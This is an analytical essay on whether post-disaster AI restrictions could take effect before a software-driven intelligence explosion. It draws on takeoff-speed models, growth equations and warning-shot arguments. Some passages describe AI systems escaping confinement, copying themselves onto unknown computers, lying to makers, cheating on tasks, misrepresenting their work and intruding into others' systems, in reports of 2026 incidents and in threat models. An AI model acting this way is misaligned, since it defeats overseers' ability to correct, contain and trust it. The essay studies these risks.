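# Would restrictions after an AI disaster come in time to stop an intelligence explosion?

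## The question: can a public backlash stop self-improving AI in time?

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems doing AI research speed up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good concluded that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that human intelligence would soon lag far behind.

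The idea of self-improving AI circulated for decades mostly in internet forums and popular books, but it is now close to a business plan. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that research staff at the leading AI companies already delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems. They are most concerned with a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and training methods while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds even better systems. A company can put an improved system to work on its successor almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. The group, which includes staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, calls the evidence for such an explosion preliminary and in places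 mixed.

After AI has begun to improve itself, an AI system might cause a disaster that frightens millions of people but leaves society functioning. Voters might then turn against the technology, and governments might ban the research. Whether a ban would take effect in time to stop an intelligence explosion depends on how long each would take, and people can estimate both times at least roughly.

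### What could stop it: Chalmers's "defeaters"

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine of at least human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. In the last step, which contains Good's idea, an AI+ that exceeds its maker by some margin builds a successor that exceeds it by at least the same margin. The successor does the same, and enough rounds lead to AI++.

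This works only if gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and regards it as the most vulnerable part of the argument. If a 10% gain produced only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would level off a little over a fifth above its starting point. He thinks larger gains per generation are more plausible than smaller ones, but this is a judgement and he has no measurements to support it.

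Each premise is also qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters or shortages of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are cases where people or machines do not want to continue creating such systems, or want to prevent it. These include active prevention "by legal, financial, and military means".

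Chalmers's distinction therefore makes a disaster and a ban different kinds of defeater. The disasters he has in mind are a global war or a runaway nanotechnology accident, which would stop technological progress by destroying the means for it. A smaller disaster would leave the data centres running and the researchers able to work, so it could stop an intelligence explosion only by prompting a motivational defeater. It would have to change what people want, and that change would have to lead to a law that takes effect.

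Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any, and he doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. He also reports that cadets and staff at the West Point military academy agreed, in a discussion with him, that the US government would not try to prevent self-improving AI, because holding back would only raise the chance that a foreign power built it first. A frightening incident might weaken that reasoning but would not remove it, since the foreign competitor would remain.

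### From incident to halt

The scenario has four steps: an incident happens, the public becomes angry or afraid, a government imposes a binding restriction (a law, order or treaty that developers must legally obey), and the research stops. People who study AI risk often call such an incident a warning shot if it alarms the public or governments while there is still time to act.

Some dangerous episodes can be stopped without the whole chain. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) uses "correction" to mean noticing that an AI system is seeking power in unintended ways and preventing it from getting any. Some corrections are easy. For example, if a laboratory sees one of its systems trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, the staff can shut the system down without involving the government. The chain matters when the developer cannot or will not make the correction alone, or when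 it deals with one faulty system but continues the research that produced it.

Each step in this chain can fail. The developer may be the only party that knows of the incident. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their most relevant systems internally first, so much automation could happen out of public view. Public anger may fade or settle on the wrong target. A government may respond with an inquiry or a voluntary pledge, neither of which binds anyone. A binding order may take a company weeks to carry out, or may not cover a second developer in another country. Even if every step succeeds, the whole process may take too long.

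### Bostrom's three speeds

How soon restrictions must come depends on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided takeoffs into slow, moderate and fast. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) restates his durations for the move from human-level AI to superintelligence: decades to centuries for slow, months to years for moderate, and minutes to days for fast. Bostrom also described what people would have time to do in each case.

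In a slow takeoff, politics works more or less as usual. Governments can try one approach, then try another if it fails. Universities can train new experts, and people who feel they are losing out can campaign. Countries that fear an arms race have time to negotiate treaties and design ways to enforce them.

A moderate takeoff gives people some chance to respond, but little time to analyse the situation or solve hard coordination problems. Bostrom thought it too short to build new political systems, surveillance regimes or computer security protocols, but long enough to apply existing ones. He thought public upheaval during those months might hinder a well-composed response, or might make possible more radical measures than calmer times would allow. A backlash could do both by producing a drastic ban that its drafters had not thought through.

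A fast takeoff leaves almost no time for deliberation and may be over before anyone notices. The outcome then depends on what people prepared beforehand. In the slowest fast takeoffs, people might still manage a very simple action, which Bostrom compares to opening the briefcase that holds a president's nuclear launch codes.

If Bostrom is right, a legislature that starts drafting after the incident can succeed in a slow takeoff but will probably fail in a moderate one, where the outcome would depend on powers already in law. This argument is based only on the takeoff durations. Bostrom did not measure how long governments take to act, which varies a good deal.

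Other writers use the labels differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, say a fast takeoff might take months, weeks or days, so a six-month takeoff is fast in their usage but moderate in Bostrom's. The duration in months is therefore a safer guide than the label. A fast takeoff also doesn't imply a particular mechanism. Carlsmith notes that AI could move rapidly from one level of capability to a much riskier one without any sudden jump, with several developers neck and neck, and for reasons other than AI improving AI.

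### The timing condition

A restriction is in time only if

disclosure lag + decision lag + compliance lag < remaining time.

The three lags together make up the response lag, the time from an incident to a restriction that works. A burst pipe in a block of flats has the same parts. Say the pipe bursts at midnight in a flat whose owner is away.

- Disclosure lag is the time from the incident to the moment when those who could act on it know of it. The neighbour downstairs sees a stain on the ceiling at six in the morning and rings the landlord, so this lag is six hours.
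- Decision lag is the time from that knowledge to a binding restriction. The landlord hesitates over the price of an emergency plumber and gives the order at nine: three hours.
- Compliance lag is the time from the order to the activity actually stopping. The plumber drives over, finds the valve and closes it at eleven: two hours.
- Remaining time is the time from the incident to the point after which the response can no longer prevent the outcome it is aimed at. The ceiling will come down at ten in the morning, so this is ten hours.

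The response took eleven hours, which was too long to save the ceiling. Nobody was very slow, and saving an hour and a half at any stage would have been enough. A caretaker with a key and standing permission to close the valve would have removed nearly all of the decision lag. The legal counterpart is a standby power, which is created in advance and lets officials halt or restrict an activity as soon as stated conditions are met. But the caretaker's permission would have been useless if the stain had taken ten hours to appear.

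The time remaining to respond differs from the length of the takeoff because it is counted from the incident, which may come before the takeoff begins or most of the way through it. An argument that Chalmers quotes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky shows how much the starting point can matter. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and AI systems as able as humans take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole endless series fits into four years. Now suppose the government always takes one year to respond to an incident. If the incident happens on the day AI systems match humans, the government responds halfway through the first doubling. If it happens three years later, all the remaining doublings are over by the time the government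 responds. Yudkowsky no longer endorses the argument, and physics would cut the series short somewhere, but while any process is speeding up and its regulators are not, the same delay allows more progress the later it starts.

Regulators may well not speed up, because human beings are hard to accelerate and many political institutions run on rigid schedules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the problem with a thought experiment in which the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happens to people who are awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare in advance, because normal policymaking would be too slow once the explosion was under way.

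Still, a slow response does not prove that people are unprotected. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) compare the typical time between consequential changes in AI capability reaching deployment with the time needed to assess those changes and respond adequately. They caution that even when the response takes longer, existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, and developers may hold back a system until further controls are ready.

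Their point about existing restrictions limits the timing condition, which applies only where a new restriction is necessary. A toy simulation in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives some idea of what rules already in force might do. It modelled agents searching for useful discoveries in a purely digital setting. A highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when some of the steps required a slow authorisation. The simulated agents could not evade the authorisation, which is a generous assumption about a superintelligent system.

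Holding systems back is less reassuring for AI research. A developer can postpone a product launch but keep using the system internally, and the feedback loop requires only internal use.

### What "too late" can mean

How much time remains depends on which outcome the restriction is supposed to prevent, and there are at least three candidates.

A restriction may come after AI has reached a given capability. If the fear is that some state will turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, an example from Chan and colleagues, then the deadline is the day a system able to do that exists. A later ban can still prevent a more capable successor, but it does not delete the existing system. The harm may also come some time after the capability because, as Luuk argues, even a superintelligent agent must wait for physical experiments to run. He concedes that this constraint is weak in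 purely digital domains. AI research is mostly digital, so the wait for experiments would delay a new weapon or material more than it would delay the next AI system.

A restriction may also come after people have lost control of AI. According to Chan and colleagues, this could happen if misaligned systems, whose aims differ from those their developers intended, corrupt the development of their successors or get around the measures that confine them. People might not realize that the restriction was too late. A developer might fully obey an order to halt all new training while a system it wrongly trusts keeps running the developer's other operations.

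A restriction may also come when nobody can find the AI system or project it forbids. Carlsmith's hard case of correction is an AI system that has hacked its way onto an unknown number of computers around the world and left copies of itself there. Human projects can be hidden too, and Bostrom expected that the participants might keep a moderate takeoff secret, whether in a covert state programme or in a small private group. If an order to stop cannot reach anyone able to obey it, the compliance lag never ends, even if the legislature decides quickly.

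These deadlines may pass at different times and in any order. Developers could spread their research across secret sites while they still controlled all their systems. They could also lose control of a system inside a single known building, where cutting the power would still stop it.

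## How long an acceleration of AI research might take

Nobody has yet observed AI systems running AI research without people, so every estimate of how much they would speed it up comes from a model. Many of these models use the same few equations with different inputs. Depending on which inputs are used, among those that serious people defend, progress becomes ten times faster in about a year, in about three years, or never.

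### Once round the loop

Chan and colleagues estimate how large a workforce a company would gain by building an AI system that does research as well as human experts and costs no more to run than today's systems. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do roughly a day's human work. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

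These copies test ideas for better algorithms, training data and code, and the company uses the results to build its next system. If each copy of that system uses less compute, the same chips can run more copies. Each copy also does better work if the system is more capable.

Several things would slow the acceleration. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. Extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Experiments need chips, and the company has no more chips than before. People may still have to do some of the tasks, and a large training run takes months however clever the staff are.

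Economists combine the first two obstacles into a single number, the returns to research effort, or r, which is how many times the software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, twice the effort makes the software four times as good, which enlarges the workforce by more than the original increase, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.5, twice the effort makes the software only 1.4 times as good, so progress continues but keeps slowing.

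### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues turn r into a timescale. They write A for the quality of the software and E for the amount of research labour, and take an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is how fast the software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β (beta) describes how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the software improves. The calculation leaves out limits on compute and data.

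Once AI systems do all the research, better software means proportionately more research labour, so E equals A times a constant. Substituting this and dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. Since r is λ divided by β, this is the same condition as r above 1.

For the exponents, they average the central estimates that Ho and Whitfill (2025) obtained from the history of three subfields of AI research. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how quickly better software alone doubles the efficiency of training. A tenfold growth rate needs about 8.5 doublings. Rounding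 up to nine gives

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Working through the doublings one at a time shows when the acceleration happens:

| Doubling of software quality | Months it takes | Months since full automation | Pace afterwards (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
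| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| 4th | 2.0 | 12.5 | 2.9 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 |
| 6th | 1.1 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 |
| 8th | 0.7 | 16.7 | 8.7 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 |

After a year, progress is less than three times as fast as it is today. The last five doublings then take less than five months in total, so a legislature that needs a year would have to start at about the first doubling. If the doublings continued forever, they would take about 19 months in total, at which point the formula gives software of infinite quality. Chan and colleagues accept that the equations must fail before then, because researchers have to solve some problems one after another and hardware speed is limited.

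The total is proportional to the length of the first doubling, and estimates of that length differ. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That works out at one doubling every nine months, which would lengthen the total from seventeen months to almost three years. They add that this measure misses some gains.

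The value of r itself is more uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9, but their 90% credible intervals (the ranges that should contain the true value with 90% probability) are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval lies wholly above 1, so in the other two subfields the data are compatible with progress that slows after full automation.

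Chan and colleagues argue that the true r may be lower than the estimates, mainly because the data come from years when compute grew quickly alongside software. Some software improvements make a big difference only at large scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute but fairly small ones when it uses little. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would probably find fewer such improvements.

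There are also reasons r may be higher. Most estimates leave out the improvements companies make to a model after its main training run and the tools they build around it. The formula also treats a more capable system as a larger number of ordinary researchers, although perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which could make their estimate too high or too low.

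### Three years of progress in one

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, gives probabilities, whereas Chan and colleagues give a single figure. Davidson and Houlden measure time from when a company fully automates its AI research, which they define as having, for each human researcher, 30 AI systems of equal ability that each think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times the research labour. They simulated many possible futures, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from ranges they thought reasonable.

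| AI progress, in years at recent rates | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. The right-hand column is worrying for anyone hoping to respond, because in about seven in ten simulations where three years of progress fit into one year, that progress took four months or less.

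This happens because Forethought assumes a jump at the start, whereas Chan and colleagues start from today's pace. Software progress immediately becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. When five AI researchers estimated how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress overall, their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. A simple economic model gives a 15-fold speed-up for software. Davidson and Houlden settled on a lower median, partly because earlier and weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy gains. They think software has recently doubled every three months, so at the median jump the next doubling takes about eleven days. (Three months in place of 4.5 would also shorten Chan and colleagues' seventeen months to about eleven.)

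After the jump, progress accelerates further only if r is above 1. Forethought's median estimate for r is 1.2, which relies heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4, which the research group Epoch AI measured in computer vision. They double this to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes systems more capable, and raise it to 4 to account for improvements after the main training run. They then reduce it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because ideas will be harder to find by 2030. The final figure is only just above 1, and a moderately different view of any of these steps would put it below 1, where progress fades.

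The two estimates are more alike in their results than in their methods. Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 implies that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress, whereas growth models usually cap λ at 1 because researchers get in each other's way. Forethought uses 0.6. If Chan and colleagues' formula used 0.6 with the same r, each doubling would take 89% as long as the one before, and the tenfold pace would arrive after about 37 months. Forethought gets a short timescale from a big jump followed by a gentle climb, whereas Chan and colleagues' calculation has no jump and a much steeper climb.

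Forethought's model also limits how efficient software can become. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before it reaches that limit, and r falls steadily as it gets closer. They therefore rule out 30 years of progress in one year unless AI research finds a radically new approach. Some of the model's simplifications make its estimate too slow, such as assuming that the stock of chips never grows. Others make it too fast, such as assuming that the company never pauses to understand what its systems are doing, check that they are safe or assess legal risk.

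Critics focused on the ceiling, which rests partly on a guess that a fundamentally better learning algorithm than the brain's might be 3 to 30 times as efficient. They asked why it could not be 300 or 3 million times as efficient. Davidson agreed that the real uncertainty was much wider than the simulation allowed. When he reran it with a far higher upper limit, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of fitting in three years barely changed. The ceiling therefore matters much more for how far an explosion goes than for whether it starts quickly.

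Training data is a harder problem for the model. Much recent progress came from text that people had already put on the internet, and no number of AI researchers will find another supply that large. Chan and colleagues note that the supply of such text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI systems can generate their own training material in subjects where a computer can check the answer, which include much of AI research but not most of biology.

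*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a group that included former OpenAI researchers, describes a faster acceleration. Two of its milestones are a superhuman coder, which matches the best programmers but has weaker judgement about what to investigate, and a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researchers at the whole job. Forethought reports that the scenario's forecasters expected software progress to be 5 times as fast at the first milestone and 417 times as fast at the second. A year of progress would then take about ten weeks at the first and 21 hours at the second. In the scenario, both milestones and then superintelligence are reached in 2027. Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the scenario's median.

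### How short one round can get

Equations like these treat improvement as continuous, as though every gain in software were immediately used for further research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines what changes if each gain can be used only after a round of improvement ends. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics.

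He compares this with the howl from a microphone that is too close to its loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length, which are so short that people hear a smooth rise. Some rounds of AI research are also quick. For example, an AI agent can rewrite the instructions and tools around it within seconds. But a better method of training a new model from scratch takes months to show results, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades.

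If each round takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's endless series of doublings, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and in theory the software could improve without limit. But if every round takes at least some minimum time, say a week, only finitely many fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so the total improvement is also finite, however large the gains per round. Even if rounds keep getting shorter, infinitely many may not fit into a finite time, because lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to an infinite time.

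Chan and colleagues say that training runs can currently take three months or more. Only five full three-month runs would fit into their seventeen months, and the last four doublings in the table above take little more than three months together. If every improvement required a new training run, a single run would have to produce all four doublings, making the software sixteen times as good. The company could avoid this by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, or by making the training quicker.

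Forethought tested the second option by requiring training runs to halve in length each time the pace of progress doubled, so the company has to use some of its gains to shorten training. This barely changed the headline probabilities, but the result assumes that training can keep getting shorter. Ord expects each kind of loop to eventually reach a minimum length. He also thinks the very short loops would soon run out of useful changes unless the rest of the system improved too. For example, an agent that keeps redesigning its own tools but never gets a better model probably won't improve much.

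Luuk's simulation supports him on one point, that choosing experiments well does not make each experiment shorter. An agent that always picked the most productive idea needed about 9 units of time to finish its discoveries when each test took one unit, and 902 when each test took 100.

Ord expects an explosion in phases. Progress speeds up while machines replace people in the loop, then grows at a much higher but steady percentage rate once the rounds can get no shorter, and finally levels off. In this picture, growth never becomes infinite, which few people believed it would, but the part that matters to governments is hardly slower. Ord says that if AI only made research run ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

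He also warns that growth rates measured over a few months cannot show which course the process will take, so measurements will not settle the question in time. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look like the start of an explosion, but growth can keep rising in that pattern forever without reaching infinity.

### Why the acceleration might stall

All this assumes that extra AI researchers remain useful when they share a fixed number of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, which is how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, the pace of research has a ceiling, however many researchers there are.

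When the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, an intelligence explosion is possible only if software improvements make new ideas so much easier to find that human researchers alone could have set one off. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible. The exponent that measures how software improvements affect the ease of finding new ideas would have to exceed 1, and it is about zero according to Chan and colleagues' figures.

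To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, so they could measure how strongly the companies shifted from people to compute. Their first analysis gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that thinking substitutes for computing very well. Their second analysis assumed that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest current models, so that each experiment gets more expensive as models grow, and it gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are worthless without extra experiments.

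So an explosion is easily possible in one version and practically ruled out in the other, though both use the same 27 data points. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions, and the data are too weak to show which is right. For instance, they had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024.

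How long an acceleration would take depends on whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. Chan and colleagues think that more research could improve these extrapolations, and an automated workforce would have good reason to do it. Still, some ideas that succeed in small models fail in large ones, and finding out which ones requires expensive tests at full scale.

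Tasks that only people can do are another possible bottleneck. If a research project takes ten weeks and one of them needs a human, even infinitely fast AI could only cut it to one week. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which tasks depend on one another in this way. Better software helps by getting more automated work out of each chip and by shrinking the share of tasks that still need people. In the ten-week project, getting more work out of each chip soon stops helping much, and further speedup depends on automating the human's tasks. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which would slow research further.

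Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop between algorithms and AI capability is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration if companies added no more people or chips. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms faster. To measure the strength of this loop, they multiply the percentage gain in capability from 1% better algorithms by the percentage gain in the speed of discovery from 1% more capability. They then add the direct effect, which may be negative, of existing ideas on the search for new ones. Progress accelerates by itself if the total is above 1.

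They express the threshold in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one scale. To meet the threshold, each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents came into use, based on engineers' reports of their own speed-ups. On that estimate, the loop is currently too weak to meet the threshold, though it has been getting stronger. They describe the calculation as rough, with vast uncertainty in both the data and the model.

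This view implies slower progress in 2026, but not necessarily afterwards. Chan and colleagues cite the same work and conclude that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that AI could become extremely good at improving AI software without becoming much better at other things. There could then be an intelligence explosion by the laboratory's own measures that changed little outside the laboratory for some time.

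Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and reject the idea of a fast takeoff. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need a long time to rearrange their work around a new technology. This is persuasive for hospitals and factories, but less so for an AI company that uses its own systems in its research, since nobody else has to adopt those systems for them to help build better ones. Their argument therefore gives more reason to expect a long delay between a dangerous capability and its widest effects than to expect the capability itself to arrive late.

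### How much of the research AI does in late 2026

The best public figures come from Anthropic. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate that work, so the estimates of this share call for some caution.

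It is still the more informative of the two, because a company could let AI write every line of code and still spend most of its time waiting for people to decide which experiments to run. If AI did 26% of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74%. The rise of 25 percentage points in five months is more striking, although the remaining tasks may well be harder to automate.

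Tests of ability show a similar pattern. In 2023 AI systems could complete research tasks that take a person seconds, and the best ones now manage tasks that take hours or days. The length of the tasks that AI can complete, which the research organisation METR tracks, has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months before. If the trend holds, by mid-2028 AI will complete projects that take people several months. The evidence for such a long extrapolation is thin. Ord points out that METR's tasks go up to only 16 hours, and METR says its current tests cannot measure beyond that.

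AI systems also fail in clear ways. OpenAI's GPT-6 could not solve some of the company's research debugging problems, which experienced staff can solve in hours or days. Systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and people then have to step in. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says of AI that designs its own successor, "We are not there yet". It adds that such a system is not inevitable but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

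The seventeen months in Chan and colleagues' calculation start at full automation, so they have not begun. Outsiders might not notice when they do. To estimate the strength of the loop properly, Cunningham and colleagues would need to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how the companies divide their research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The companies hold most of that information and publish little of it.

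## When an alarming incident happens and when people learn of it

An early incident leaves a government more time to respond than a late one, but early incidents come from weaker AI systems, which mostly do less frightening things. An early incident may therefore alarm nobody, and one that causes widespread alarm may come when little time is left. A government also loses time while only the company knows about an incident. In one case in 2026, a government found out 84 days later.

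### Why a clear warning may not come in time

In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody should count on a warning shot. They think the damage an AI system does will not grow in step with its abilities. They expect systems that try to deceive people or escape to fail harmlessly until they are capable enough to succeed, at which point nobody will be able to stop them. There may therefore be no stage at which a system does something unmistakably alarming while people can still respond.

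They point to how people have reacted so far. Around 2010, some people expected the world to take notice if an AI system ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. Systems have since done both in laboratory tests, and most people were not alarmed. It was fair to object that the tests were contrived, the behaviour was rare, and the systems may have been playing a role. But each attempt that people dismiss also makes the next one less newsworthy.

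Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would draw the right lesson from a disaster. A superintelligent system would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people a chance to shut it down, so a disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a weaker system. Developers could then blame something other than the race to superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers might say they had to hurry to build better AI defences against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, developers might say a smarter system would have seen through the trick.

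Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is Covid. Before the pandemic, specialists had warned about leaks from laboratories and about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or more infectious. Nobody has settled whether a leak caused the pandemic. They argue that even a small chance that one did was reason enough to ban the riskiest experiments, which few scientists perform and which have brought little benefit. In August 2025, when they were writing, such research continued around the world with few restrictions.

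The example is less discouraging if investigators can establish the cause of an AI incident. Opponents of a ban on gain-of-function research could say that the virus probably came from an animal. An AI company could not point to another cause in this way if its own records showed its system breaking into someone else's computers.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States responded by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Similarly, a minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence research even if that research had not caused it, but people in government would have to want the ban beforehand and be ready to push for it.

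A disaster would be more likely to lead to a ban if it were shocking, sudden, and apparently caused by AI. People would also have to respond by opposing AI development rather than asking for more of it.

An engineered pandemic would shock people, but they might never learn that AI was involved. Scientists still dispute where the 1918 influenza began, and a virus designed with AI's help might carry no trace of that help. The best evidence might be in an AI company's chat records, if the company had kept them and was willing to look. An attacker could make those records harder to piece together by splitting the work between several accounts, or avoid creating them by running a model on private computers. A country would also want AI's help in developing vaccines during a pandemic. Its government would have little attention to spare for AI research, which might continue at nearly the usual pace.

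Military AI arrives in small steps, many of them secret, so there may be no single moment that shocks anyone. Voters are also likely to want more robots when a robot replaces a soldier in a dangerous position, and generals will want to catch up if a rival country's drones suddenly become much better.

An attack on power, water or fuel supplies seems a better candidate. In 2021 criminals hacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. The attackers never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company halted the pipeline, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid was technically more advanced and cut off about 230,000 people, but it lasted only a few hours and made little impression abroad. People seem to react more to disruption of their daily lives than to the attacker's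 skill. Even so, companies would present AI as the best defence against further attacks, and if a hostile state was responsible, people would direct most of their anger at that state.

### Whether people need a disaster

Some people who worry about AI think that governments could act without a disaster. Concern has grown for more than a decade, and it grew quickly in 2026. Unemployment could turn voters against AI even if no system escaped control. Less harmful incidents also get attention. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to control the pace of AI development. On this view, most people have yet to pay attention to the danger, rather than having considered and dismissed it.

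Politicians may also have a personal reason to act before a disaster. They could usually wait for one before regulating a product because they were unlikely to be among the victims, but a superintelligent system outside human control could kill them too. If they believed that, they would probably treat the risk as they treat the threat of war. Nuclear weapons are an encouraging precedent in one respect, since governments understood how destructive they would be before anyone had exploded one.

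The precedent is discouraging in another respect, because it shows that a government that takes a technology very seriously may try to develop it before others do instead of restraining it. The American government responded to the danger by building the bomb itself, for fear that Germany would do so first. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but could not agree on how to do it.

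A shock can also either slow a technological race or speed it up. The Soviet Union sped one up on 4 October 1957 by launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans already knew about Soviet atomic bombs and missile tests, but a satellite passing overhead alarmed them far more. Before Sputnik, Congress had been stingy with the National Science Foundation, giving it $3.5 million in its first full year when the plan for it had proposed $33.5 million. By 1959 the foundation's annual budget had tripled from its level before the launch, and Congress had passed a law to expand American education.

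The response to an AI incident may therefore depend on whom people blame. If a domestic company was careless, the government can regulate it. If the incident shows that a foreign competitor is ahead, many people will want their own companies to go faster. Concern that builds up beforehand could help in the first case, because a government that had already debated a restriction would have less left to decide.

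### How long it took to learn of the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI systems from several companies got into other organisations' computers without their developers intending it. None of these incidents was a disaster, but they give some idea of how long an incident can go undisclosed.

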